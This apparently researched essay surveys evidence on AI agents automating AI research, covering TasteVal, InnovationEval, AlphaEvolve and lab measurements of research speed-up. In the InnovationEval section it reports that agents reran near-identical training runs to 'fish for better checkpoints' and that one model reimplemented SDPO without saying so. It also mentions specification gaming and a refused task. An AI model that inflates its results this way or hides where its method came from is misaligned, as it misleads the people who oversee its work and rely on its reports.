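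*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a test of research judgement, gives the example of a small project to choose 500 million tokens of training text from a pool of about 5 billion in nine languages, so that a small language model predicts all nine as well as possible. Someone has to decide that the question is worth asking, then design an experiment, such as giving each language an equal share without filtering as a baseline for later attempts. The pool has only 12 million tokens of Zulu, so an equal share of 55.5 million means repeating the Zulu text more than four times. Someone then has to write the code, train the model and interpret the result. If the model predicts Zulu badly, the repetition may have hurt, or the Zulu pages may be mostly menus and cookie notices.

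*TastyBench* (Mahajan and colleagues, 2025) calls choosing a research question "strategic taste" and deciding how to investigate it "tactical taste".

### Writing the code and running it

Agents have improved most at carrying out experiments that somebody else has designed. CORE-Bench tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI systems succeeded about 20 percent of the time in 2024 and had saturated the test fifteen months later. In a passage quoted in BeInCrypto's *Anthropic Admits AI Is Learning to Build Better AI Faster Than Expected*, Anthropic also judged that Claude's code was somewhat worse than its engineers' in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026.

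OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, describes a similar change. By mid-August, the research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every day of human work. Several teams that held office hours for colleagues with broken experiments saw attendance fall, and one stopped holding them. But agent time measures effort, so an agent that fails for eight hours still adds a full day. Over six months, people also had to intervene at least once in more than half of the tasks that agents completed successfully and that would take a person four to eight hours.

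In November OpenAI published a follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). Udinmwen (2026) reports its main figures in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. Agents completed 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own and succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs, but they failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference, which means running a trained model to answer users. Engineers who can make large models run quickly therefore still have a scarce skill, though it won't stay scarce for long if Lambert's forecast is right.

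### Designing the experiments

To measure judgement separately from coding skill, Jaffe and Sherburn divided the work between two agents. The model they were testing could only describe experiments in words. A coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, ran them on a single H100 chip and reported the results. The 24 human experts, who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, used the same coding agent and couldn't use AI to plan or interpret experiments. At least two experts attempted each of the eight tasks, and the best attempt on each became the standard. Every attempt could use up to 40 hours of chip time.

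A model's score is a compute multiplier:

multiplier = chip time the expert needed / chip time the model needed for the same result

A model that takes 20 hours to match an expert's 40 hours of work gets a multiplier of 2. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 got 2.3, equivalent to matching that work in about 17 hours. Its attempts cost $282 each on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including pay.

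The 95 percent confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, mostly because results differ so much between tasks. Opus 5.5 refused to do one of the eight tasks. Jaffe and Sherburn are more confident in the trend, in which the multiplier of the leading models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every three months after that.

But the multiplier mainly reflects how much sooner the models reach the expert's result. When Jaffe and Sherburn instead compared the quality of the final results, the models' scores relative to the experts' doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration.

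The tasks also came with a quick and reliable score, which real research rarely provides. Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, so models had to invent their own measure of progress. The multiplier of an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop could be due to chance. The comparison was also unfair to the model, since the experts had done the easier version. Still, the drop suggests that knowing what to measure is a large part of the work.

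The models also produced no new ideas. Jaffe and Sherburn had a language model sort 540 of the models' final submissions by originality, and it found none with a component that wasn't already in the literature. The human experts didn't produce one either. Of their submissions, 20 percent tuned a standard recipe, 72 percent combined known components and 8 percent changed a component. Forty hours on one chip is probably too little for most people to invent anything, so we can't tell from this test whether experts are more inventive than models.

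Newer models make somewhat bolder changes. *TasteVal* found that models before OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol rarely modified a component. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a similar change in a contest to train a small image classifier as fast as possible. Two earlier models made most of their gains by shortening the training schedule, while Anthropic's Fable introduced new ideas.

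### Telling an improvement from luck

People had a clearer advantage at interpreting results. Two training runs with identical settings give slightly different scores, because the starting weights and the order of the examples are random. In the *TasteVal* transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest experts measured this variation in their first experiment and later ignored any smaller improvement from a single run. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. It also put several training runs into one experiment, whereas people usually changed one thing at a time.

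Models are getting better at predicting what an experiment will show, which can make running it unnecessary. Jaffe and Sherburn had several models predict the scores of 1,173 experiments, given the earlier results from the same project. Predicting that each experiment would score the same as the last one gave an average error of 0.61 on their scale, and random variation alone accounts for at least 0.21. Models have closed about half of the gap between those two figures. If the trend continues, they will have closed 90 percent of it around October 2030. That progress is much slower than the growth in the compute multiplier.

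Anthropic has tested whether Claude can recognize when a project is going wrong. It showed models real research sessions up to the point just before the researcher made a mistake. According to BeInCrypto, Claude Mythos Preview suggested a better next step 64 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent for a model from November 2025. Because the test uses only cases where the researcher made a mistake, it can't show how often the model would have talked a researcher out of a good decision.

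### Choosing the question

The evidence that models can pick a good question is much weaker. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had experienced researchers compare pairs of proposals for AI safety research. The researchers discussed their disagreements and revised their scores, and the final test kept only the 92 pairs with a strong preference. Baig and colleagues estimate that a human researcher would agree with the preferred answer on 77 percent of these pairs. Fable 5, the best model they tested, agreed on 60 percent, and on 48 percent when it used little reasoning.

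Tossing a coin would give 50 percent. The standard error of a 60 percent score on 92 pairs is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 92) = 0.051

so the 95 percent interval runs from roughly 50 to 70 percent. Fable 5 may be only slightly better than chance, and it is very probably worse than the researchers.

*TASTE* measures whether a model shares the judgement of today's researchers, who may be wrong. A vision researcher who preferred neural networks in 2010 would have done badly on a test like this, because most of the field thought they were unpromising. Nobody knows yet which of the proposals would have led to important results.

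Models may be able to learn this kind of judgement from records of past decisions. In *Machines acquire scientific taste from institutional traces*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) tested eleven frontier models on management research pitches, and the models barely beat chance. After fine-tuning on journals' publication decisions, models could make distinctions that neither the frontier models nor human experts had managed. Journal decisions reflect fashion as well as quality, so such a model might learn to imitate editors. But an AI company's records of which of its experiments worked are better training data than any journal's decisions.

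At OpenAI, high-level planning made up very little of the text that agents produced in August. That is partly because a researcher can describe a project in a paragraph, while the code for it may run to thousands of lines. But OpenAI also says that people still set research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. Anthropic similarly cautions that Claude hasn't yet shown the taste to choose the problems that matter most.

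### Why InnovationEval gives a different answer

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) answer "not yet" and describe a test from Epoch AI that covers a whole project. In this test, InnovationEval, an agent has to match a human discovery published too recently for the agent to have read about it. The discovery was SDPO, a training technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 GPU-hours, 75 times the *TasteVal* limit, to invent a technique that would beat a strong existing method.

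Sol achieved 15 percent of SDPO's improvement, after adjusting for its slower training and for gains from changes outside the scope of the task. It seems to have done this by copying methods it already knew. A more generous reading, without those adjustments, puts the figure at 35 percent. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement.

Both agents also made their results look better than they were. They repeated almost identical training runs until a lucky one came up, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". If a method has no effect and scores from identical runs vary with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average. A manager who saw only that run would think the method worked. The image-training contest avoids this problem by running each solution 200 times, which makes the average about 14 times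 as precise as a single score.

Newer models probably had the SDPO paper in their training data, but they still didn't match its result. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly reimplementing SDPO, without mentioning it. Fable 5.1 began to implement SDPO but stopped after several negative experiments. The method does work, so this situation called for the kind of conviction that Sutskever describes.

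Agents did no better in a study by Kirgis and colleagues, which MINT's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) summarises. The study gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of compute to work on them. The agents did all the engineering without help, but made no substantial progress on the questions. The researchers who wrote the papers gave the results 2 and 1 out of 6. Among other things, the agents misjudged what was worth publishing, didn't backtrack when an approach wasn't working, and responded uncreatively to flaws in the research design. Two projects are a small sample, and the judges may have been hard on an attempt at their own work, but the agents failed even though they didn't have to come up with the questions.

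These results don't contradict *TasteVal*. Suppose known methods can bring a task to 100 points, and a new idea would add another 30. A model that reaches 100 points in half the expert's time gets a multiplier of 2, even if it would never reach 130. *TasteVal* measures how fast a model reaches scores that experts can also reach in 40 hours of chip time, whereas InnovationEval tests whether it can reach one particular high score, so the same model can do well on one and badly on the other. Fable 5.1, which gave up on SDPO, had a multiplier of about 1.7 on *TasteVal*, although the interval of 0.76 to 3.81 means it may not have beaten the experts.

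InnovationEval also sets a harsh standard, because SDPO was a successful idea and most human researchers given 3,000 GPU-hours would probably not find anything as good. The result shows that these agents can't replace a successful research team, but they may still be as good as an average researcher. It also covers only one discovery.

### How AlphaEvolve searches for algorithms

AI systems can find new algorithms when people set up the search well. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in 2025, searched for ways to multiply matrices, a calculation that neural networks perform constantly. The ordinary way to multiply two 2 × 2 matrices takes 8 multiplications of single numbers. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to do it with 7. A 4 × 4 matrix is a 2 × 2 arrangement of 2 × 2 matrices, so using Strassen's method at both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of 64. AlphaEvolve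 found a method that takes 48 when the entries are complex numbers.

The search works like this:

1. People write a starting program, mark the parts that AlphaEvolve may change, and write a second program that scores any candidate.
2. AlphaEvolve picks some earlier candidates from a database and puts them in a prompt with their scores. It favours high scorers but keeps some variety.
3. A language model proposes changes to the code.
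4. The scoring program runs the new candidate, starting with cheap tests so that bad ones fail early.
5. Promising candidates go into the database, and the process repeats.

In the matrix problem, AlphaEvolve edited a program that uses gradient descent to look for multiplication methods, rather than editing the methods directly. Google's researchers scored each version of the program on the fewest multiplications it achieved and on how many of its random starts reached that number. The second measure mattered because most edits would have left the best count unchanged, so a search scored on the count alone would have had almost no guidance, like a network learning parity.

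The older architecture searches chose from a menu of components that experts had prepared, whereas AlphaEvolve can write any code the language model can generate. People still supplied the goal, the test and the computing budget, and they had to choose problems where a computer can check the answer quickly. Many valuable engineering problems meet this condition. For example, AlphaEvolve made an important calculation in Gemini's training 23 percent faster, which cut the total training time by 1 percent. It would be much less useful for a question such as why large models generalise worse than people, because nobody knows how to write a program that scores the answers.

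### What companies measure

Tests like these use small projects, so AI companies have begun to measure how much of their own research AI does. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, estimates that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. The estimate uses ratings from Anthropic's own models.

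AI systems can do a large share of the work without an equally large gain in speed. If Claude did 26 percent of a fixed amount of work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, the whole would take 74 percent as long, so research would go 1 / 0.74 = 1.35 times as fast. The share can also rise when agents take on extra work that nobody would have paid a person to do, which may be useful but doesn't free anyone's time.

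In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani (2026) report that METR, an outside research group, checked Anthropic's progress more directly by analysing about 11 weeks of internal data and interviewing staff. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and believed that AI help was much of the reason. Anthropic's compute also grew, which must make the effect of AI help harder to isolate.

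Outsiders also have difficulty checking the conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. In a review of an earlier Anthropic report, METR (2026) had given little weight to a staff survey about AI use, partly because of its sample size and partly because people answer such questions inaccurately. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* concludes that the existing evidence isn't good enough to forecast the automation of AI research and depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release.

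### Whether compute for experiments sets the limit

Even an excellent automated researcher has to test its ideas, and the tests need chips. If a company already uses all its chips, faster coding mostly lengthens the queue of experiments waiting to run. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher who stresses that some colleagues disagree, applies a similar argument to coding. If everything besides coding is a strict bottleneck, faster coding can raise output only up to a limit. Suppose researchers spend half their time on code. Writing it eight times as fast would let them finish about 1 / (0.5 + 0.5 / 8) = 1.8 times as many projects, and they would finish twice as many if coding took no time.

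Researchers disagree about how much faster staff would have to work to double overall progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* quotes Anthropic's estimate that doubling progress would take roughly ten times the productivity gain it had observed, which would mean staff working about 40 times as fast. The essay estimates that 5 times as fast would be enough, and interprets a model by the AI Futures Project as implying about 8.

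One way to compare these figures is to assume that, if compute grows as before, making researchers s times as fast speeds up progress by a factor of s^a. If a given s doubles the rate of progress, then a = ln 2 / ln s.

| Estimate | Labour speed-up that doubles progress | a | Progress if labour is 10 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | about 40 | 0.19 | 1.5 times |
| AI Futures Project | 8 | 0.33 | 2.2 times |
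| Redwood Research | 5 | 0.43 | 2.7 times |

All three estimates imply that adding labour alone has strongly diminishing returns. They are guesses, and the data on how well companies can substitute labour for compute are too poor to show which is most accurate.

An incident at OpenAI is some indirect evidence that chips are scarce. In August 2026, the company restricted research with its Astra models for security reasons, and the number of chips allocated to one kind of Astra training fell by 59 percent in a week. About 85 percent of the freed capacity went to other models. Researchers evidently had plenty of other experiments waiting, though this doesn't show how valuable those experiments were.

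The main reply to the compute argument is that better judgement saves compute, and the *TasteVal* multiplier measures that saving. AI can also think more before each experiment. When Jaffe and Sherburn forced Opus 5.0 to keep reasoning between experiments, it became about 1.4 times as efficient with chip time, at 53 percent more total cost, though the interval of 0.86 to 2.18 is consistent with no gain.

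Jaffe and Sherburn then put their three-month doubling time into the AI Futures Project's model, to see how often better taste alone would make AI research accelerate without limit. This happened in 88 percent of simulations, up from 51 percent. They call this a naive extrapolation, and it assumes that AI gets better at choosing problems as fast as it gets better at designing experiments. In a second model, research can sustain its own acceleration only if AI takes over nearly everything. It can't do so if a third of research spending still goes to people and more than about 30 percent goes to experiments.

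I think the reply works better for small experiments than for large ones, because good judgement can eliminate many pointless small runs but can't shrink a full-size run that is necessary. *TasteVal* used one chip and ran one experiment at a time, so it provides no evidence on whether models can predict which small results will hold at the scale of a frontier model.

### Which skills are becoming scarce

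The research skills becoming less scarce most quickly are coding a clearly described experiment, watching training runs and fixing broken infrastructure. Combining published techniques is probably next. The *TasteVal* experts mostly did this, and Opus 5.5 did it with less compute and at about a thirtieth of the cost. A student whose main strength is getting a new paper's method to work on another dataset can't rely on that skill for long.

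Designing a good test is becoming more valuable because agents can improve almost anything that has a reliable score. Checking results is also becoming more valuable, since someone who receives 50 promising reports from agents a week needs to notice when an agent kept only its luckiest run. Statisticians and experienced experimenters already know how to do this, and it doesn't require knowledge of the latest architecture. Choosing questions is the hardest part to hand over so far, but the evidence comes from a few small tests, and Gong and colleagues' result suggests that training could make this easier to hand over.

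A scarce skill doesn't necessarily create many jobs. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes one future Anthropic considers, in which people still set the direction of research but a company of 100 can do the work of 100,000. The few people who choose the questions might be extremely well paid, while far more people compete to join them.

Beginners may also find it harder to acquire judgement. Researchers have usually learned it by running experiments and seeing which ones fail, and companies will have less reason to pay novices for that work. But a student who directs agents can see the results of many more experiments in a year than earlier students did, if someone pays for the computing power.
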